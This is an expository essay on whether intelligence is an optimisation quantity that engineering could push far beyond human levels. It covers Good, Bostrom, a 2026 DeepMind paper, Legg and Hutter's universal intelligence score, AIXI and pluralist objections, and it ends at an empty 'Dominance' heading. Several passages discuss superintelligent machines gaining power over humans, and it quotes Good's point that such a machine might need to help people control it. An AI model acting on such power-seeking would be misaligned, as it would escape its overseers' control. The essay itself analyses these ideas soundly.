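# Intelligence as optimisation, and the claim that engineering could make it unbounded

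## The claim and where it comes from

On the optimisation view, intelligence is how well a system achieves goals across a range of tasks and environments. By this definition, a chess program, a rat and a physicist all have some degree of intelligence, regardless of what they are made of or whether they have experiences. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) combine this view with two further claims, about bodies and biological limits. They conclude that machines could far exceed humans in intelligence and gain great power in the process.

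### Three claims

One system is more intelligent than another if it performs better across tasks, regardless of its inner life. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stipulates for the sake of argument that only behaviour counts, meaning the outputs that a system produces or is disposed to produce. He does so for the practical reason that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

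If performance is what counts, a living body matters only for what it contributes to performance, and something else might contribute the same. Chalmers argues for this by claiming that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, and that engineers will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. By the behavioural rule, the simulation would be intelligent. The artificial version need not be a conventional computer, so someone who suspects that the brain uses some unusual quantum process can still accept the conclusion, provided that engineers could use the process too.

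The remaining claim is that biology sets the human ceiling. Nerve cells are slow compared with transistors, skulls are small, lives are short, and people pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing. An engineer building a mind from computers doesn't start with these constraints. Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be close to the limits of what physics allows. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sees no good argument that humans are near the maximum intelligence possible even for biological creatures. Defenders then expect power to rise with intelligence, much as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition.

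A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may agree that intelligence is performance but hold that only a creature with a body and a history could perform well across a wide range of tasks. Someone else may grant that the upper limit on intelligence is high but doubt that the extra intelligence would bring much power.

### From Good to Bostrom

The usual starting point is a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Irving John Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would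 therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers omits this condition when he quotes the passage. It shows that Good assumed such a machine would have power and that people might need its help to contain it.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast of the timing but doesn't affect the argument about whether intelligence has a ceiling. His guess about how the machine would be built has held up better. He expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. He declined to guess how later machines, designed by other machines, would be built.

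In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would create beings of greater than human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that they would drive progress beyond human control. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected nonbiological intelligence to match human intelligence within 25 years and then "soar past it", because information technologies keep accelerating and machines can share knowledge instantly.

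The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition that most later writers use. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms human beings at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else doesn't qualify. The definition compares the intellect with humans and sets no upper limit. It also doesn't specify what the intellect is made of. In an earlier definition, Bostrom explicitly left open whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious.

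### The current version

The fullest recent statement of the claim is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind on how AI might develop after it reaches the human level. Its co-authors include Hutter and Shane Legg, who together devised the universal intelligence score, a mathematical measure of intelligence. The paper treats intelligence as a continuum, in the spirit of that measure.

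They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already surpass people at many tasks and fall short at others, so the first AGI under this definition would be superhuman in many respects from the start.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence, the "ASI" of their title, than Bostrom does. A single AI system can run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether to compare it with a person or an organisation. They choose the organisation, and require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. The system must reliably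 beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology and accumulated culture of 2010, because otherwise they could win any contest by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

Nobody could stage this contest, so the standard works as a thought experiment, but it still helps in interpreting evidence. A system that equalled human experts at everything but surpassed them at nothing would fall between the team's AGI and its superintelligence. A model that beats one expert at one task falls far short of both.

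The team expects machines to pass the human level because computers can do things that brains cannot. An AI system can read several books in seconds. More computing power lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can move to better hardware. Engineers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and many copies can pool their experience directly. All of these advantages grow as computers improve.

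Most of them, however, are advantages of speed, memory and number, and several defenders of the general claim deny that speed is intelligence. Chalmers assumes that running faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He called a fast human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different quality, which he found hard to describe. Hutter finds speed and intelligence difficult to separate, since a faster agent in the same environment has more time to think before each decision and will often decide better. There is therefore good evidence that engineering lifts biological limits on speed, memory and copying, but the claim that this also produces minds better in kind needs separate evidence.

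Genewein and colleagues say the result would be "neither all-knowing nor all-powerful". Signals could not travel faster than light. Experiments on weather, organisms or economies would often have to run in real time, because no simulation is precise enough to replace them. Building things would still take time and energy, measurements would have finite precision, and some mathematical questions would remain impossible to answer by computation.

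### What "unbounded" can mean

Words such as "explosion" and "runaway" suggest growth without end, but the authors who use them hold rather different positions.

Taken literally, unbounded means infinite, and there is an argument that AI could reach infinite speed and even infinite intelligence. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff presented it in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by human designers, and that AI systems then take over the design. Their first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers, who quotes the argument,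 adds that if each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would also pass every finite level in that time.

He does not believe this would happen. Relativity and quantum mechanics rule it out, and so would a finite supply of energy. By 2010 Yudkowsky's article was labelled "obsolete", and he no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the mathematics of such growth and is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to go to infinity in reality. Modellers typically assume that their equations stop fitting the world before then. Ord also points out that an infinite value can be harmless. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes at that kind of task, which on another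 scale is a score of 100 per cent.

A more common position is that intelligence has a limit far above the human level. Hutter uses games to explain what such a limit would be. In a world that contained only noughts and crosses, a simple program could learn the perfect strategy, and no being could play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to its end, but this takes too much computation to carry out in practice. Players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. The real world resembles chess in that the universal intelligence score has a maximum that no computable agent reaches. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the maximum, though he "cannot rule it out".

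"Far above" still covers a range of heights. Even an ideal reasoner, Ord notes, would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could lose a game stacked against it. Below that ultimate limit he lists several others at which progress might stop:

- the matter and energy within reach;
- the best possible silicon chips;
- the best possible neural networks;
- gaps in the data available for training;
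- some weakness in the AI system that began the process.

The weakest position is that nobody yet knows where the bound is. Genewein and colleagues are certain that limits exist, and they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together. But they say that no one can reliably forecast where the ceiling lies. The limits they list do not settle, for example, whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

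Neither Good nor Vinge states an upper limit on intelligence. Good's claim that humans would be left far behind would be true whether the limit were very high or didn't exist. Penguin, the publisher of a later book by Kurzweil, advertises human intelligence enhanced "a millionfold" by 2045 through direct connection to AI, which is a huge but finite increase.

A proof that no machine can be omniscient or compute without limit therefore refutes none of these authors. An effective objection would have to show that the ceiling is close to the human level, that greater intelligence brings little extra power, or that "levels of intelligence" has no clear meaning. Defenders can also make a mistake, by concluding that the ceiling is very high because nobody knows where it is. It could be only a little above the best human organisations.

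Someone can also believe in a high ceiling without believing in an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and each generation speeds up the next. Genewein and colleagues treat such self-improvement as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of algorithm and large groups of cooperating AI systems. Without an explosion, human engineers might still approach a high ceiling slowly.

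### What the evidence has to settle

Much of the evidence comes from present-day AI and relies on a few recurring terms. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Developers first adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts a vast collection of text as well as possible. This stage is called pretraining. It is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards good results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and Ord warns that progress may level off where no such check exists. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually the share of tasks a system completes. In the theory of intelligence,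 an agent is anything that acts on an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. In current engineering, the word usually means a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, which works through a task in many steps and receives the result of each before choosing the next.

Chalmers concedes that his argument assumes that intelligence exists and that we can compare systems by it. Ord observes that even researchers who agree that intelligence is real disagree about what it is. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence on whether intelligence is a well-defined quantity and, if it is, whether removing the limits of biology raises it, and power with it, without evident bound.

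## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

The best-known attempt to make the optimisation view exact is the universal intelligence score. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that statement mathematically, which gives a single number for any agent.

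### Building the score

An agent and its environment take turns. The agent is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards, where each reward is a number between 0 and 1.

One example is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will change its guess. The goal is part of the environment, so giving the agent a new goal requires writing a new environment.

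Scoring an agent's performance in one environment as a single number then requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to later ones. This decision can change which agent scores higher. Suppose a cautious agent immediately finds a reward of 0.9 per round and stays with it, while an exploring agent averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the cautious agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing one discount rate for all environments by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment has its own reward schedule. In the coin game, the prize could be ½ in the first round, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on. An agent that always guessed one head would earn ½ in total on average.

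Finally, the results from all environments have to go into one sum. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. The score gives simpler ones more weight, using a measure called Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. The full formula is:

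Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024.
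- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations that fit the evidence, the simplest deserves the most belief. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is to add two, but Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Most people would call 10 the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights, which largely determine the formula's result.

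The score ranks very simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low, one that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, and one whose table covers the last two rounds scores higher still. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores below the agent with the simple table because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. Human brains specialise in signals from the human senses, so people might score no higher than some learning programs.

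### The maximum, and the agent that reaches it

The score cannot exceed 1, because it is a weighted sum of total rewards that are each at most 1, and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights have this limit because no valid program is the beginning of another. If a program is written bit by bit by tossing a coin, the chance of producing a particular program of length K is 2^(−K), which is the corresponding weight. Any sequence of tosses can begin with at most one valid program, so these chances add up to at most 1.

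Every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one of the environments, which they call hell, gives no reward whatever the agent does, and another, which they call heaven, always gives the full reward. Intelligence is therefore bounded on the best-known formal version of the optimisation view.

A machine could gain a great deal of power while its score hardly moved, so the bound on the score is less restrictive than it looks. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, going from hopeless to perfect chess would raise an agent's score by at most 2^(−1000), a negligible amount. Laboratories, markets and wars are more complex than chess, so performance in them would count for even less. Two agents with almost equal scores could therefore differ enormously in what they could do in such settings.

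The agent that reaches the maximum is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. To predict, it starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity as in the score. After each round it adjusts the weights to reflect how well each hypothesis fits what has happened, and it forecasts with the reweighted mixture. To plan, it looks ahead a fixed number of steps, considering each possible action and the observations and rewards that might follow. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at each later step.

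AIXI needs no instruction to explore, because an action that is likely to yield useful information already has a higher expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes how AIXI would learn chess from only wins and losses over many games. At first it would make illegal moves and lose at once. It would soon learn which moves are legal, then learn to put off defeat for 20, 30 or 40 moves. Eventually it would win a game, by luck or by guessing that checkmating the opponent brings a reward, and it would play perfectly from then on.

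*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) sets out the proof of a bound on how fast the predictive half learns. The expected squared errors of its predictions, summed over all time, total at most 0.69 times the number of bits in the shortest description of the true environment. An ideal learner therefore makes only a limited amount of error, however long it runs.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

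Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, one would have to know whether each shorter program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this.

Some incomputable quantities can still be approached step by step, by a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the correct one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI cannot be computed even in this way. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equal in value, and no program can reliably detect such a tie. This obstacle disappears if the agent may choose an action that is nearly the best. With a small change to the definition of value as well, this near-optimal version can be approached step by step, though nobody could tell when the program had settled on its final answer.

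AIXI therefore cannot be implemented exactly, but agents can in principle come as close to its score as one likes. Leike and Hutter show this with a lookup table of what AIXI would do in every possible situation during the opening rounds, after which the agent can do anything. If the table is long enough, the later rewards are too small to matter. The table is finite, so a computer could follow it, but nobody has a way of filling it in.

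*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) outlines a brute-force substitute that considers only programs up to a certain length, each with a time limit. Its computing time doubles with every additional bit of permitted length, so allowing programs ten bits longer takes about a thousand times as long. The environments this adds have a small and shrinking share of the total weight. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect brute-force methods to need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for linear gains in intelligence.

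Planning has the same problem. The work grows as the number of possible action-perception pairs raised to the power of the number of steps ahead. Veness and colleagues encode noughts and crosses with 9 actions and 19,683 possible boards. An agent that didn't know the rules and looked nine steps ahead would have to consider more than 10^47 sequences.

The team's agent samples a few thousand random futures instead of considering all of them, and it predicts with a restricted family of models instead of all programs. After 500,000 rounds of experience, with 2,500 simulated futures and about four seconds of computing per move, it played noughts and crosses close to optimally against an opponent who moved at random. A simplified poker game with three cards took 5 million rounds. These results showed that the theory could guide a working program, although the games were tiny and the program learned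 them slowly.

Modern language models may be a better approximation of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a very large network to predict internet text resembles the predictive half of AIXI under limited resources, and that adding search and planning would supply the other half. They call these arguments incomplete and acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of recent progress in AI.

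### Changing the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language in which the programs are written, known as the reference machine. An object that takes two bits to describe in one language may take far more in another, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

In two example environments, an agent presses one of two buttons each round. Repeat rewards it for pressing the same button as before, and Alternate rewards it for switching. The Stayer always presses the same button, earning a total of 1 in Repeat and 0 in Alternate. The Switcher always changes, earning 0 in Repeat and 1 in Alternate. Machine A has a built-in word for repetition but has to spell out alternation, while Machine B has a built-in word for alternation but has to spell out repetition.

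| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for Repeat | 2 bits, weight 1/4 | 5 bits, weight 1/32 |
| Shortest program for Alternate | 5 bits, weight 1/32 | 2 bits, weight 1/4 |
| Score of the Stayer | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Score of the Switcher | 1/32 | 1/4 |

The Stayer is eight times as intelligent as the Switcher on Machine A and one-eighth as intelligent on Machine B, although neither agent has changed.

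The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in the score, although mathematicians often regard it as harmless. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant. Here the constant is 3 bits, which hardly matters for a string a million bits long. But complexity is an exponent in the score, so a constant of 3 bits multiplies weights by up to 8, and a constant of 100 bits multiplies them by up to 2^100.

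The example leaves out all other environments, but Leike and Hutter proved that the same thing happens when every computable environment counts. They constructed machines that give nearly all the weight to one environment. In the simplest case, the agent's first action in that environment sends it permanently to heaven or hell. For any version of AIXI, one can choose a machine so that AIXI's first action sends it to hell. AIXI then scores close to 0, and an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

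A bad machine can also spoil AIXI itself, since AIXI's initial beliefs come from the machine. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" set of beliefs in which any departure from some fixed way of acting very probably leads to hell. As long as AIXI expects more than a very small reward from acting that way, it never departs from it, and so never learns that the belief is false. In a task where it should predict the next bit, it could get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Pure prediction avoids this problem because the next observation arrives whatever the forecaster said, so evidence eventually corrects the beliefs, whereas an agent partly chooses which evidence it will see. Leike's later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a set of beliefs that stops the time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

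A further theorem, which does not depend on a reference machine, also makes it hard to rank agents. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments no agent dominates any other, because wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. Legg and Hutter had already given an example of such an environment. A stranger offers someone twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the answer is "yes". But at the thirteenth note, he shoots anyone who says "yes". A person not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "no" at that point and survive.

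Defenders reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the machine. They propose restricting the choice to simple machines, and they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents that cope with a wide range of environments. The button games show how broad ability might reduce the effect. A Learner that experiments briefly in each game and then does whatever earns the most reward would earn 0.9 in both. Its score would be 0.9 × (1/4 + 1/32), or about 0.253, on either machine, which puts it ahead of both the Stayer and the Switcher.

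A different machine could still reverse this ranking, however. If Machine A needed 10 bits for Alternate instead of 5, the Learner would score 0.226 and fall behind the Stayer's 0.25. The reply therefore needs a principled way to exclude lopsided machines, and nobody has found one. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily the others can simulate them, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that standard.

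Researchers have had more success in fixing the agent than in fixing the measure of intelligence. Extra exploration can free AIXI from bad initial beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it for a while. However, Leike and Hutter warn that one such exploring agent has to take actions it already knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. The score of an agent that explores better also still depends on which universal Turing machine someone chooses.

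The definition still gives a family of scores, one for each way of weighting environments. Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally and would allow a version that gives more weight to tasks that interest people now or will in the future. On that reading, "more intelligent" means more intelligent relative to a stated range of tasks. The claim that machines could far surpass humans can still be true and important, provided that it holds under every weighting that people have reason to care about. The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett is more sceptical, arguing that software has no intelligence apart from the hardware that interprets it.

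### No free lunch

Another objection is that no method can be good at everything. It is based on a group of mathematical results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. The best known, from David Wolpert and William Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), concern methods that search for the best value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. Averaged over every possible function, all such methods, including random search, perform equally well.

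Suppose a predictor has seen the bits 0, 0 and must guess the next. If all three-bit sequences are equally likely, 0, 0, 0 is exactly as probable as 0, 0, 1, so any rule for guessing is right half the time. The earlier bits contain no information about the next one, so the predictor cannot learn from them.

The theorem depends on the assumption that every possible function, or every sequence, is equally likely. Almost all of these are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short programs to produce them. The theorem therefore describes performance in a world with almost no patterns. The actual world has many patterns, since objects keep their shape, seasons return, and a few short equations describe an enormous range of physical events. A learner that looks for such patterns has an advantage over one that doesn't,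 and the advantage can carry over from one field to another.

Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorem does not apply to their score, because its weights are unequal. They accept that someone might prove a more general theorem that limits every computable agent, but they know of none. They add that if such a limit existed and humans exceeded it, this would prove that something in the human mind cannot be computed.

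The theorems still count against one version of the optimisation view, which treats intelligence as the power to succeed at any task. General ability depends on the learner's assumptions matching the world's regularities. A machine can use those regularities better than a human brain does, but intelligence doesn't help it where there are no regularities.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. The agent is outside the environment it reasons about and receives signals from it. It cannot represent itself as a machine inside that environment that other things could copy, slow down or damage. It also cannot represent another AIXI, so if two of them played each other, neither would have a correct hypothesis about its opponent.

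This is a serious gap in an ideal of superintelligence, because any real machine would be a physical part of its world and would probably share it with others of its kind. According to Genewein and colleagues, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues addresses both problems by placing the agent within its environment and enlarging the set of hypotheses to allow for other universal agents. That makes the ideal more coherent, but it still depends on initial beliefs and is no closer to something an engineer could build.

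### Learning efficiency and optimisation power

The universal intelligence score does not depend on how much time or memory an agent uses. Legg and Hutter would accept a gigantic table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough, and they note that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Fox (2024) disagrees in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, however good the answers were.

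The AI researcher François Chollet objects on different grounds in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. His formula weighs how far the system had to generalise beyond what it had seen against the prior knowledge and experience it needed. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge, and one reaches master level at an unfamiliar game after 100 practice games while the other needs 10 million. On this definition, the first is more intelligent, even if the second ends up slightly stronger.

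This kind of efficiency has a ceiling on any given task, because no learner can reliably identify the right answer without a certain amount of evidence. Skill has a much higher limit, if it has one at all. A machine that already learned as efficiently as possible could keep gaining skill from more experience, including the pooled experience of a million copies. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition can therefore say that intelligence is bounded, perhaps not very far above the human level, and still expect machines to become vastly more capable than people.

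In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by how well they satisfy an agent's goals, then finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is how many times you have to halve the full set of outcomes to get down to that share. An outcome in the best half is worth 1 bit, one in the best thousandth about 10 bits, and one in the best millionth about 20. To measure intelligence rather than raw optimisation power, Yudkowsky also considers the resources the agent uses and its ability to work across many domains.

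Measuring optimisation in bits raises a problem like that of the reference machine, because someone must decide how to count outcomes before calculating what share of them is better. The maximum score depends on the task. A lock with 1,024 combinations, only one of which opens it, offers exactly 10 bits, so a superintelligence and a child who both open it get the same score. Where the possible outcomes include every arrangement of the matter in a factory or a cell, the maximum is enormous, though physics limits which arrangements anyone can reach. If there is always a better and rarer outcome, the scale has no maximum.

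## Is intelligence a single quantity?

Someone can accept that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many environments and still deny that it is a single quantity like height. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take this position in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all minds, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent.

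In the usual account of AI progress, systems move along a single line from narrow programs through human-level AI to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion seems to need such a line too. A graph of exponential growth plots some quantity against time, and intelligence can't be that quantity if minds can't be ranked from less to more intelligent.

### The human standard and the missing weights

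The human level is the main reference point on the scale of intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that it keeps moving. People once thought of chess as a summit of human intellect, but stopped when machines mastered it. More recently the human level has moved in the other direction. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its Astra model. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told him that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

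The human level of intelligence is also vague. To give a mind an overall score, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score. And it is hard to justify using humans as the standard at all. Apes can't spell, but they presumably have general intelligence too. People learn language easily, but they are poor at abstract logic, hold very little in working memory and soon forget what they learn.

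Replacing the human standard with a better one would still leave the problem of choosing weights. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to combine it with solving word puzzles in one quantity called intelligence. Yet leaving it out would exclude much of what human brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that there are too many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to sort and weigh them. One instance of this problem is that changing the reference machine can reverse rankings.

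Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel. They hold that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its tools, culture and surroundings, so comparing the intelligence of agents from different contexts makes no sense. They imagine Fred, a prehistoric master of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools than Fred with far less effort, but it would be odd to conclude that he is more intelligent.

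Barack and Jaegle apply the same reasoning to a machine that outperforms the smartest human at every task people now do. They think it unfair to compare the machine with people as they are today, because people in a world with such a machine would have access to its technology. This shows that a comparison has to specify a context, but it doesn't rule comparisons out. Genewein and colleagues specify one by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010, and Barack and Jaegle accept comparisons on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed context.

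*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) divides researchers into realists, who think intelligence is one capacity measurable in every system, and pluralists, who think it is many capacities, each tied to its context. Pluralists often cite desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of distance and direction. This method would fail badly in a forest, where an animal does better with landmarks. But if we give up comparison altogether and count every strategy that works in its own setting as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

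Chilson and Schwitzgebel mostly avoid this drawback because they still treat general intelligence as a matter of degree. An agent has a more general intelligence if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment, and they grant that a chess program is narrower than a human "by almost any plausible metric". The same distinction matters in a dispute over the term AGI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and several co-authors want to abandon the term, partly because a definition limited to human abilities isn't general, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already said that people making similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain can be very general without being able to do everything.

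### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the category of "savant systems", which the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) introduced in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. These systems far exceed humans in some respects and have serious deficits in others. Schneider puts today's chatbots in this category. They can draft a ten-page paper in seconds, but when she finished her paper in January 2025, they invented facts and tended to agree with whatever their users already believed.

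Schneider contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", her term for AI whose cognitive abilities match those of a normal human. She thinks machines could reach superintelligence without passing through strict AGI, which many writers treat as a necessary stage. Even if engineers removed all of a chatbot's deficits, it would still read and write far faster than any person, and nobody would slow it down just to match human speed. People waiting for humanlike AI might therefore fail to notice that AI had already surpassed them.

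Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mind "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think as people do. A strange intelligence can show superhuman insight and then make an error that almost no human would make, even within one field, so one should be careful about drawing conclusions from single results. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do humans, as optical illusions show. A high IQ test score is also weak evidence of what a language model can do elsewhere, because the link between such scores and wider ability, if it holds at all, was found in humans.

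They also predict that people will keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two are built differently. This doesn't follow from the absence of a single scale, because a system's abilities could be very uneven and still all exceed the human level. Schneider allows for this, since she thinks a savant system could become a superintelligence.

### Whose skills count

Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, objects to how AI researchers choose the tasks. People formed their idea of intelligence by watching living creatures, whose intelligence is ultimately the capacity to survive and breed. He argues that AI researchers reduced intelligence to solving problems, particularly to the skills in language and formal reasoning that modern societies prize, and then presented the result as universal. He calls their notion "anthropocentric, culture-bound, and even specific to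 a generation".

Bruiger argues that "superintelligence" and "mind-in-general" rest on this notion and so have no coherent meaning. The phrase "mind-in-general" implies that someone has studied many kinds of mind and found what they share. In his view, AI researchers instead took a few isolated features of human performance and used them as the plan for an artefact. Deliberate reasoning is only a small part of what a brain does, since most of its work is running a body.

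The charge of false universality is fair against anyone who treats exam results as a measure of intelligence in general. It is less fair against Legg and Hutter, whose score does not favour skills that people admire. The charge of incoherence is harder to defend, because a chess rating has a clear meaning even though chess is one culture's game.

Bruiger also says that modern societies prize these skills because they give an advantage in dominating nature, other creatures and other human groups. If he is right, someone who wants to know whether machines could become powerful has good reason to select them.

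### Dominance

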